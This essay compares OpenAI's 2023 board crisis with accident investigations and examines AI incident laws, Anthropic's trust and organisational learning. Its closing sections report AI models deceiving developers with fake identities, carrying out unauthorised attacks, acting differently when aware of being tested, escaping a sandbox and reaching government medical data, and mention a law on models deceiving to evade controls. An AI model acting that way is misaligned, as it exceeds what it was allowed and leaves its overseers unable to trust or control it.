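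The Rogers Commission also criticised the decision to launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued the night before that it was too cold to launch. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice, and NASA's most senior officials never heard about the dispute. Many readers concluded that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly risked the crew's lives.

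The sociologist Diane Vaughan began with much the same idea and expected to write about managers who broke rules to meet their targets. She changed her mind after years in NASA's archives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she showed that several supposed violations had followed the agency's procedures. Engineers had been finding damaged seals since the early 1980s. Each time, they studied the damage, judged it tolerable and recorded it as an acceptable risk, and each safe return made the next decision easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986, people who thought they were being careful had accepted a good deal of damage that the original design did not allow.

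The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers gamble, one can punish them or give safety officials a veto. A veto is less likely to help if the whole organisation has gradually redefined what is safe, because the safety officials have probably redefined it too.

In 2003, the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia adopted much of Vaughan's approach. NASA had come to treat foam strikes like the one that fatally damaged Columbia as a maintenance problem. The board gave NASA's culture as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident, and concluded that the agency had not corrected the organisational failings behind the Challenger disaster. This second case strengthens Vaughan's explanation considerably, although the board had heard from her and may have been looking for what she had found.

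Her account also has critics. Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought it played down how far managers simply used their power over engineers on the night before the launch. Both sides rely largely on records that the commission collected in 1986. Ten years later, a researcher with different questions drew a different explanation from those records, which suggests that keeping and opening an archive can matter more than the first report based on it.

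Nobody can yet say whether OpenAI's history has a similar pattern. Toner and McCauley describe years of small failures to inform the board, which the directors had tolerated. If their account is accurate, the directors had also grown used to failures they should have challenged earlier.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An airliner carries flight recorders that nobody on board can edit. OpenAI had messages and documents, but people chose what to write down, and Sutskever sent his memo in an email designed to delete itself. Accident investigators can also test a broken part or a sample of hull, but nobody can rerun the weekend of 18 November to see whether a fuller explanation would have kept the staff calm.

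Air accident investigators usually assume that nobody wanted the crash, so Annex 13 works less well when somebody caused it on purpose. Kathleen Fox, then head of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, told a parliamentary committee that the annex was meant for accidents involving weather, human error or mechanical trouble, not for armed forces shooting down an airliner (openparliament.ca). The country where a plane comes down normally leads the investigation, even if its own forces shot it down. Ukraine handed the investigation of flight MH17 to the Dutch, but no country has to do this.

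Each side in a fight over control of a company may deceive the other. An investigator who asks only why each action seemed sensible could describe a deliberate lie as a gap in communication. Refusing to assign blame encourages honest people to talk, but it gives someone whose job depends on a false story little reason to tell the truth. An inquiry into a boardroom dispute therefore has to decide who told the truth, a question Annex 13 is meant to leave to the courts.

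Aviation investigators protect what witnesses tell them and publish their own findings, but a company that hires a law firm can usually keep both secret, because the law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. The public has therefore seen WilmerHale's conclusions but not the evidence behind them. It has also seen testimony from Musk's lawsuit, but there is no neutral body to analyse it.

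Finally, people can still dispute whether OpenAI's governance failed, whereas everyone agrees when a plane has crashed. An AI investigation board would need a definition of failure before it could open a case, and companies would have strong reasons to lobby for a narrow one.

### Who could investigate an AI company now?

Laws on AI incidents are recent and apply mainly to what AI systems do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws' definitions.

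The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report a "serious incident", in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report anything else. They do not have to report near misses. OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023 was not an incident or malfunction of an AI system, so this duty would not have covered it.

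California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after a company loses control of a model or someone gains unauthorised access to it. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition.

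SB 53 also covers some events that have not yet hurt anyone. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases catastrophic risk. The company has no duty to report a chief executive who deceives the board. The law's definition also would not cover the release of a model without the internal safety review, unless one of the listed incidents followed.

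Public databases define incidents more broadly but have fewer powers. The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. Its founders wanted to copy aviation's success in learning from failure. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined the database's 962 incidents and their 4,743 reports, and found that it depends mainly on the news media, which seldom know what went wrong inside a company. Only 48 incidents had a response on record, even though the editors had been asking developers and users of AI systems for one.

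Richards and colleagues mention one exception. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, a researcher was able to identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. Official investigators had already published detailed reports on the crash because it was a transport accident, but most other incidents have no investigator with access.

A similar repository, AIAAIC, comes closer to covering a board dispute. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it defines an incident as a sudden event that becomes public, takes the form of a disruption or crisis, and causes or could cause harm. The OpenAI crisis arguably qualifies. But AIAAIC also relies mostly on published reports, and it cannot compel anyone to answer questions.

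Researchers have begun to work out which records investigators would need. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, consider AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as buying things or writing software. They want companies to keep logs of what the system did, documents about how it was built, and details of the tools it used, and to give these to investigators on request. Such records can be sensitive, so public databases rarely contain them. The equivalent records for a board dispute would be minutes, messages between executives, and safety committee records.

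Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve evidence of who approved what and how staff could raise concerns, so that investigators can tell whether poor governance contributed to an incident. However, investigators would normally ask for these records only after an AI system had gone wrong, so a board's loss of control over a company whose products work well would not lead to an inquiry.

Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three repositories, with one news article per entry, and classified the reported responses to 6,893 of them. They consider one category, avoidance and denial, harmful because it delays information that regulators, courts and the public need. That criticism is fair if the accusation is true, but news reports alone are often not enough to tell. Altman's denial would go in the same category whether or not he was honest.

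Outside auditors could come closer to covering a board dispute. An auditor who checked what executives tell the board could notice the kind of problem Toner describes before it led to a dismissal, but one who checked only the testing and security of models probably would not. If a company chose and paid its auditors, their independence would be open to the same doubts as WilmerHale's.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Would it cover a board dispute? |
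|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious harm from an AI system | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Listed incidents involving advanced models | No |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Not by itself |
| AIAAIC | Sudden public crises that could cause harm | Arguably, but it has no investigators |

Some public bodies can already get evidence about a board's decisions without an accident investigator. American state attorneys general supervise charities and can demand documents from them, which gives them some access to a company that a nonprofit controls. Courts can compel testimony, as Musk's lawsuit showed. But both exist to enforce the law, so witnesses have good reason to speak through their lawyers, and neither has to publish an explanation if nobody broke the law. No public body now has the job of finding out why an AI company's board failed and telling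 other boards what to change.

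## When does a lesson apply to other organisations?

Some lawyers and academics have drawn lessons from OpenAI for a very wide range of boards. *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, offers eight lessons for boards "across industry sectors", both for-profit and nonprofit. Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, hope to reach for-profit and nonprofit directors, venture capitalists and regulators.

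Some of the eight lessons don't depend on the crisis at all. One is that American law makes the board responsible for a company and treats the chief executive as its delegate. Others are predictions, such as that the staff's victory could embolden employees elsewhere to defy their own boards. That depends on whether those employees are in a similar position, which a study of OpenAI alone cannot show.

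### What one case can show

The political scientist John Gerring calls a case typical if it fits a known pattern and deviant if it breaks one. A typical case helps show how the pattern comes about, and a deviant case can help reveal an overlooked cause. OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive is a deviant case because he came back, which dismissed chief executives seldom do. The case drew attention to the staff's ability to leave together, which few people had considered.

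In 1975 Harry Eckstein described crucial cases, in which a theory ought to do either very well or very badly. Robert Michels had supplied a famous example in 1911. He thought a few leaders end up controlling every organisation, and he looked for evidence in European socialist parties, whose commitment to democracy should have prevented this. He found that small groups ran those too, which is more convincing evidence for his theory than finding the same thing in an army.

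Toner and McCauley argue that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. The bylaws support this claim, since the independent directors held no shares and a majority of the board could dismiss Altman. But the directors also faced employees who were about to sell shares, a very large corporate partner and an unusually popular chief executive. A company with the same bylaws and fewer of these pressures would have had a better chance of governing itself, so self-governance could still work elsewhere.

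One case can disprove a claim that something always happens, but it cannot show what usually happens. Even if 19 out of 20 boards made their dismissals last, the one whose dismissal was reversed would get most of the attention.

The same logic counts against a popular lesson from the crisis, that a nonprofit board cannot restrain an AI company's chief executive. This is also a claim about every case. OpenAI is one example consistent with it, but a single nonprofit board that succeeded would refute it.

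### The cases nobody hears about

Because boards that settle a quarrel in private seldom tell anyone, a collection of well-known cases of AI oversight will consist mostly of failures.

Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how misleading this kind of selection can be. Scholars had looked at fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, noticed that their governments had suppressed trade unions, and concluded that suppression helped growth. When Geddes added slower-growing developing countries, the relationship disappeared, because many of those countries' governments had suppressed unions too.

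Jerker Denrell described the opposite problem in 2003. People who study business mostly see the companies that survived. A risky strategy may ruin many companies and make a few rich, so an observer who sees only survivors will think it works well.

In an invented example, 100 boards try to overrule their chief executives, 80 of whom are popular with staff. Twenty boards lose, and four of those defeats become famous.

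| Result | Boards | With a popular chief executive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous defeats | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Obscure defeats | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| All defeats | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Successes | 80 | 64 | 80% |

Boards lose to 16 of the 80 popular chief executives and to 4 of the 20 unpopular ones, which is 20 per cent of each group, so popularity makes no difference. But all four famous defeats involve a popular chief executive, and a commentator who knows only those four will probably conclude that boards lose because the chief executive is popular. If the famous defeats were picked at random from all 20, there would be a 38 per cent chance that all four involved popular chief executives. The real chance is probably higher, since a fight over a popular leader makes a better story.

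Nobody can fill in this table for AI companies. Boards that quietly back down or quietly win are both missing from the public record, so we can't tell whether the known cases make oversight look weaker or stronger than it is. But an analyst can still ask how common each feature of OpenAI is at companies where nothing went wrong. For example, technology start-ups routinely give their staff shares, and very few of them have had a revolt like OpenAI's.

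### What had to be true at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors tried to remove Altman and failed, but that is too little evidence to conclude that a nonprofit board cannot restrain an AI company's chief executive. A board can restrain a chief executive in smaller ways, such as by refusing to release a product, and employees are less likely to resign over a delayed release than over the loss of their leader.

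OpenAI's nonprofit now has a power of this smaller kind. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can also stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

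The crisis of 2023 is evidence about a structure that OpenAI no longer has. Outsiders can't easily tell how well the current structure works. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI has to publish very little about how it governs itself. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, though Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, does not.

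Even as a claim about removal, the lesson needs scope conditions. Several circumstances may have contributed to the board's defeat.

- *Money.* Employees expected to sell shares at a price that the dismissal put in danger.
- *Somewhere to go.* Microsoft was ready to hire them as a group.
- *Silence.* The directors had not given the staff a reason they could check.
- *No allies.* Microsoft wanted stability, and no shareholder had a vote with which to support the directors.
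- *Defections.* Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied the case against Altman, both signed the staff letter.

The testimony has not settled which of these mattered most. Other organisations had some of them and lacked others, so comparing cases can help.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic designed its own answer to the problem before the OpenAI crisis. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published three weeks before Altman's dismissal, describes a trust that would elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and eventually three. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says the trustees have no financial interest in the company and calls the arrangement an experiment that it is "not yet ready to hold […] out as an example to emulate".

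Like OpenAI's old independent directors, the trustees have a duty to a mission and own no shares. But they cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, and would have to rely on the directors they had chosen to do it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market filing rules out any authority for the trust over daily management or strategy.

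Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026. The trust fills four of the seven seats on its board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this share lapses once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

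The trust controls the board on paper, but in practice its majority has depended on keeping every seat filled. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority for the first time. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found that the seat was still empty in October, which left the trust with three of the six sitting directors. The chief executive could break ties at that time, though probably not in a vote on his own job. Either way, three votes out of six would not have been enough to dismiss him.

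The staff also have a formal role that OpenAI's employees lacked. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, explains that this role concerns one of the trust's four directors. If the trust chooses that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. The vote would affect only one seat, but losing that seat would end the trust's majority. In a quarrel between the trust and the founders, employees loyal to the founders could therefore decide who controls the board without threatening to resign.

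The trustees' independence is also uncertain. They choose their own successors, but Anthropic's board chose the original five. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left the trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. A trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient with it, though Cuéllar's move does not show that he was. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the selection of trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

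Several of the conditions at OpenAI could recur at Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which own Anthropic shares without votes, both employ AI researchers and could offer jobs to its staff, as Microsoft did to OpenAI's. Anthropic's employees no longer depend on one private share sale, but the sudden dismissal of the chief executive could cut the market price of their shares within minutes. American securities rules require a listed company to announce promptly that its chief executive has left, but not to explain why.

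The trust has had no public confrontation with Anthropic's leaders, so it can't be counted as a success or a second failure for this kind of oversight. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

### Google's ethics council

In March 2019, Google announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

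Google's council is a poor test of whether a board can restrain a chief executive, because it could only give advice and managers could abolish it at any time. It is better evidence of what staff can do. Unlike OpenAI's staff, Google's employees had no share sale at risk and no joint job offer from a rival, yet they helped bring down an oversight body within days. They were also objecting to their managers' choice, whereas OpenAI's staff were defending their chief executive, so a powerful workforce can weaken either managers or the body that oversees them.

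### Boards that dismissed founders

Ordinary companies provide many more cases. Noam Wasserman studied 212 American start-ups founded around the turn of the century, and reported in 2008 that half of the founders were no longer chief executive after three years. Four out of five founders who gave up the job did so under pressure. These figures would look very different if founders could usually force their way back, although Wasserman did not count how many returned.

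The directors of Men's Wearhouse, an American clothing chain, dismissed its founder, George Zimmer, as executive chairman in June 2013. They gave no reason at first and published a detailed explanation only about a week later. Zimmer did not return. A board can evidently survive several days without explaining a dismissal if the business keeps running.

Five large investors in Uber, the ride-hailing company, forced its co-founder Travis Kalanick to resign as chief executive in June 2017, after months of scandal. More than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but they were a small part of the workforce, and he never got the job back. Uber's employees held shares that they could not easily sell, much like OpenAI's, but at Uber the investors supported the chief executive's removal.

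The closest parallel to OpenAI is Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain. In June 2014 its board dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, a grandson of the founders, during a long family feud. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped delivering food, customers stayed away and the shelves emptied. About two months later, the rival side of the family agreed to sell him its shares, and he returned. The workers had a generous profit-sharing scheme to protect, but unlike OpenAI's staff they had no rare skills and no company like Microsoft ready to hire them. The board dismissed Demoulas again in 2025, without a comparable revolt.

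| Case | Were the reasons public early? | Could the staff stop the business? | Was an employer ready to hire them together? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Reversed |
| Market Basket, 2014 | The feud was | Yes | No | Reversed |
| Men's Wearhouse, 2013 | Not for about a week | No sign of it | No | Held |
| Uber, 2017 | The scandals were | Few tried | No | Held |

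Only the column about stopping the business matches the results. Microsoft's offer may still have been decisive at OpenAI, where resigning together was the obvious way for the staff to stop the business. But four famous cases are a small and biased sample, and a fifth might easily break the pattern.

### A narrower lesson

These comparisons suggest roughly that a board may be unable to make a chief executive's dismissal last if most of the people who keep the company running want him back and can bring it to a halt. They are more likely to want him back if the board stays silent, and they can act more easily if another employer is ready to hire them.

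The lesson isn't limited to nonprofits, because Market Basket's board belonged to an ordinary family company and lost in much the same way. Nonprofit control may still matter indirectly. At Uber, investors with votes and money applied the pressure that made the chief executive's removal last, while OpenAI's directors had no such investors behind them. A foundation that wants to remove a chief executive would need support from elsewhere, such as senior managers or a regulator.

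The lesson also doesn't cover ways of restraining a company other than dismissing its chief executive. OpenAI's current safety committee could be effective at blocking a release even if the foundation would struggle to remove Altman.

The narrower version is easier to prove wrong than the advice that boards should be careful, which can be made to fit almost any outcome. If a united workforce walks out over a dismissal and the board still gets its way, the condition is not enough by itself. If the staff keep working but the dismissal is reversed because investors or a government intervened, the lesson has left out another way for boards to lose.

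### Do organisations learn from failures?

Knowing which companies a lesson fits helps little if companies don't learn from failures. The best-known evidence that they do comes from rocket launches. Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) found that organisations learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. According to strategy+business, they estimated that organisations still had 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures a year later, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge kept fading at those rates, 56 per cent of a failure's lessons would remain after five years, and less than 1 per cent of a success's.

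Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan (2002) studied accidents and lesser incidents at American airlines between 1983 and 1997. Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had varied causes later had fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan think varied causes force an airline to investigate more deeply, because it cannot keep blaming the pilot. Specialised airlines got most of this benefit, while those with a broader range of operations learned more from other companies' experience.

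*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* casts doubt on a method that much of this research uses. Researchers typically count an organisation's past successes and failures, then check whether each total predicts the next result. The paper tested this method on random data in which nobody could have learned anything. Across 1,000 trials, the method wrongly found an effect more than 99 per cent of the time.

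One cause of the error is easy to see if you sort the attempts by how many failures came before them.

1. The first group contains every attempt up to and including the first failure, the next group runs up to the second failure, and so on.
2. Every complete group is therefore a run of successes that ends in one failure.
3. Within each group, the failure always comes when the count of past successes is highest.
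4. The method treats this as evidence that successes make failure more likely, and it credits past failures with making the next attempt safer.

The paper then used records of American liver transplants between 1989 and 2011. The standard method suggested that hospitals learned a good deal from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the same method found about twice as much "learning" when the deaths were random. A better test, which looked only at recent operations, found little sign of learning. If the previous patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk was about 70 per cent higher, although the margin of error was wide.

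The paper lists both the rocket and the airline research among studies that used similar methods, but does not claim to refute either. Each differs from the standard method in ways that may reduce the problem. The airline finding about varied causes is probably less affected, because it concerns variety rather than a running total of accidents. The rocket figures deserve more caution, and it would be unwise to rely on 89 per cent as a measure of how long a company remembers.

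Field research gives more reason for pessimism about learning. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame. They usually said 2 to 5 per cent, but admitted that their organisations treated 70 to 90 per cent as blameworthy. Employees who expect blame hide their mistakes, so the organisation can't learn from those mistakes.

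Learning can also wear off. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) describe a cycle of learning and forgetting in which a serious error turns a firm's attention to safety. As the error recedes, the firm drifts back towards other goals until another serious error restarts the cycle. A company's reforms in the months after a crisis are therefore weak evidence that it has changed for good. Reforms that survived several years of commercial success would be stronger evidence.

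All these settings differ from an AI company's boardroom. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launch failures as "high profile and hard to conceal". Hospitals have thousands of similar operations to compare. An AI company's engineers are in a somewhat similar position when they test and release one model after another, so these studies may be a reasonable guide to how they learn from technical faults. But the company's directors may face only one serious dispute with a chief executive in their careers, and may never agree on what went wrong.

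In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai advises organisations to examine small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a major one. But people often misread near misses. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants rated a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster by luck about as highly as one whose mission had simply succeeded, and higher than one who had made the same decisions and been unlucky. People who knew about earlier lucky escapes also became more willing to take the same risk.

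Anthropic's empty board seat may be an example of a weakness that went untested. From May until at least late October 2026, the directors chosen by the trust were not a majority of those sitting on the board, and no public harm followed. This is little evidence that the vacancy was harmless, because the trust would have needed that seat if it had fallen out with the founders, and no such quarrel happened during those months.

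## What should be done while the explanation is still disputed?

Three years after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, witnesses still disagree about whether he deceived the board and why the board lost. Directors and legislators elsewhere have to make decisions in the meantime, often ones that don't depend on which explanation is right. Someone who thinks Altman lied and someone who thinks the board was careless should both want the next board to write down its reasons before it dismisses anyone.

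### Measures that help whichever explanation is right

The table below compares six measures under three explanations. All three may be partly true, so each column assumes only that one of them was the main cause. The entries are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see whether the last column changes too.

| Measure | Altman misled the board | The directors were careless | Staff and investors could overrule any board | Helps under |
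|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the reasons before a dismissal | Yes | Yes | A little | Every explanation |
| Publish an outside inquiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every explanation |
| Protect staff who report concerns | Yes | Yes | A little | Every explanation |
| Check second-hand claims with the people named | Yes | Yes | No | Two |
| Create statutory oversight | A little | No | Yes | Mainly one |
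| Tell the largest investor first | No | Yes | Harmful | Only one |

Putting its reasons in writing takes a board a few days and risks a leak. If Altman misled the directors, a document with dated examples would have given the staff something to check. If the directors were careless, they would probably have noticed the gaps in their case while writing it down. The document would have helped less with employees who mainly wanted to protect their shares.

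An outside inquiry helps other boards find out which explanation is right, although it comes too late to help the board that lost. Unlike WilmerHale, the investigators would need to be independent of the new directors and publish their full findings.

Protecting staff would have made the directors less dependent on Murati for evidence. It would also remove one way a company can buy silence. In 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it in order to keep their vested shares. Banning such agreements would not stop employees from siding with a chief executive who is making them rich, so this measure has only "a little" in the table's third column.

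Checking claims takes little effort, but it can reveal the board's plan. A conversation with Jason Kwon, the company lawyer, could have settled one accusation in Sutskever's memo, but Kwon might have told Altman. A board can reduce that risk by having outside lawyers ask about several subjects at once, or by leaving the riskiest conversations until the last day. Even a board with perfect evidence can still lose a dispute with employees who have other jobs waiting.

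The OpenAI crisis is a strong argument for statutory oversight only if outside pressure would have defeated any board. A law would bind a company even if its employees threatened to leave. If the main problem was dishonesty, a chief executive who misled his directors might also mislead a regulator, although the penalties would be heavier. If the main problem was the board's carelessness, appointing better directors would be a simpler remedy. People can still favour a statute for other reasons, such as the danger of the models themselves.

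Nadella's advice to call the largest investor first is the riskiest of the six, because it would make matters worse if investors already have too much power.

### Deciding whether to wait

A measure that would help only if one particular explanation is right may be worth delaying, depending on how much harm the delay would do, how likely new evidence is to change the choice, and how easy a mistake would be to undo.

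Suppose a foundation is considering giving up control of an AI company because of what happened at OpenAI. It sees a 70 per cent chance that this would fix a real problem, a gain it values at 10 points. If it is wrong, it loses 15 points, because it could hardly get control back. It loses 1 point by waiting a year, but by then new testimony will show who is right.

1. *Act now.* The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
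2. *Wait.* The foundation will give up control only if the testimony supports doing so, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

The foundation should wait. Now suppose it is considering regular meetings between directors and senior managers instead, with the same benefit and the same chance of being right. The only difference is that it would lose 1 point if it had to undo a mistake by cancelling the meetings. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1 = 6.7, while waiting is still worth 6, so it should start the meetings.

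Waiting also makes sense only if the evidence is likely to arrive. If a year has only a 20 per cent chance of settling the question, waiting to decide about control is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 2.4, slightly less than acting at once. In November 2023 nobody could count on a lawsuit that would put Sutskever and Murati under oath. Anyone who proposes to wait should say where the new evidence will come from.

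### The price of a missed opening

The obvious objection to waiting is that politicians and directors pay attention only briefly. Dramatic events make it easier for people who want the same reform to act together, but they may have moved on by the time a careful investigator reports.

Anyone who takes a year to study the causes of a failure could miss a safety promise signed within weeks, as the autumn of 2026 shows. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said the companies were gambling with people's lives. By the end of the month the heads of the leading AI companies had met President Trump and signed a promise to do more about safety. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026), a report on a Ukrainian news site, describes the promise as non-binding and apparently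 written in a hurry.

In the foundation example, if there is a 50 per cent chance that the change will no longer be possible in a year, waiting is worth 0.5 × 7 − 1 = 2.5, the same as acting now. If the chance is higher, the foundation should act now, even though it could be making a mistake it can't easily undo.

So the objection is sometimes right, but reformers can often use an opening to pass measures that would help under every explanation, and give the riskier ones an expiry date. An expiry date limits the harm from a mistake, though it also gives opponents a second chance to defeat a good law when fewer people are watching. A vague promise can also be made more specific later. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

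### Writing a lesson that can be checked

The lesson "boards should communicate better" can never be proven false, because any board that loses could have communicated better. A lesson that people can check needs five parts.

| Part | What to write down | Example from the OpenAI crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What to do, and what should follow | Boards that give staff documented reasons on the first day will reverse fewer dismissals than boards that stay silent. |
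| Scope conditions | Where the claim applies | The chief executive is popular, and the staff can stop the business. |
| Probability | How likely the claim is to be true | 70 per cent |
| What would overturn it | Evidence that would make its author give it up | Over the next six such disputes, boards that explain themselves lose as often as the rest. |
| Review date | When to look again, whatever has happened | 17 November 2028 |

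The author should fill in the fourth row before any new case arrives. The forecasters Tetlock studied found reasons to keep their theories after their predictions failed. Finding such reasons is harder for someone who has already said what failure would look like.

No single result can refute a probability of 70 per cent, but someone who records many lessons with probabilities can score them. A common method is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70 per cent claim scores 0.3² = 0.09 if it proves true and 0.7² = 0.49 if it proves false. Someone whose 70 per cent claims come true seven times in ten will average 0.21 on them, while someone who always says 50 per cent will average 0.25. That difference is small, so it takes a long record to distinguish good judgement from luck.

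### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and one of whether it reported its own actions truthfully.

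Reporters described OpenAI's decision differently. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay prompted by OpenAI's own researchers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says OpenAI scrapped the model but planned to build later versions from the same base. The blogger Zvi writes that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

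Five days after the announcement, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI. Robinson had helped draft the company's main set of safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and need safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson argues that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports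 quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

OpenAI replies that it slows down when it needs to, and it can cite what it did that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August, gave two reasons for slowing down: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, and its new monitoring used about 20 per cent more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI gave up training time and computing power to take these steps, which makes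 them better evidence of caution than a statement would be.

### Was the oversight working?

The answer depends on what OpenAI's safety tests were for. They worked if they were meant to stop the release of a model that failed them, but if they were meant to prevent harm, the company's safeguards had already failed by September. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Jackson, OpenAI agents also got into Australian government medical data, and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks. A test run just before release cannot prevent accidents with models still in development.

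GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, but GPT-6 Astra may also have been a low standard. A new model can match its predecessor and still be unsafe if the predecessor was unsafe. On the day of the announcement, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models. For instance, it had invented fake identities to deceive software developers. The institute noted that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use.

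At least three readings of the decision fit most of these facts, but they predict different things.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The tests have real power. | OpenAI will hold back another model when a rival has just released a better one and few politicians are watching. |
| The culture is too hasty for the tests to make up for it. | Agents will keep causing harm before release, and outsiders will find some of the incidents first. |
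| Holding the model back was convenient. | Delays will stop once computing power is plentiful and political attention fades. |

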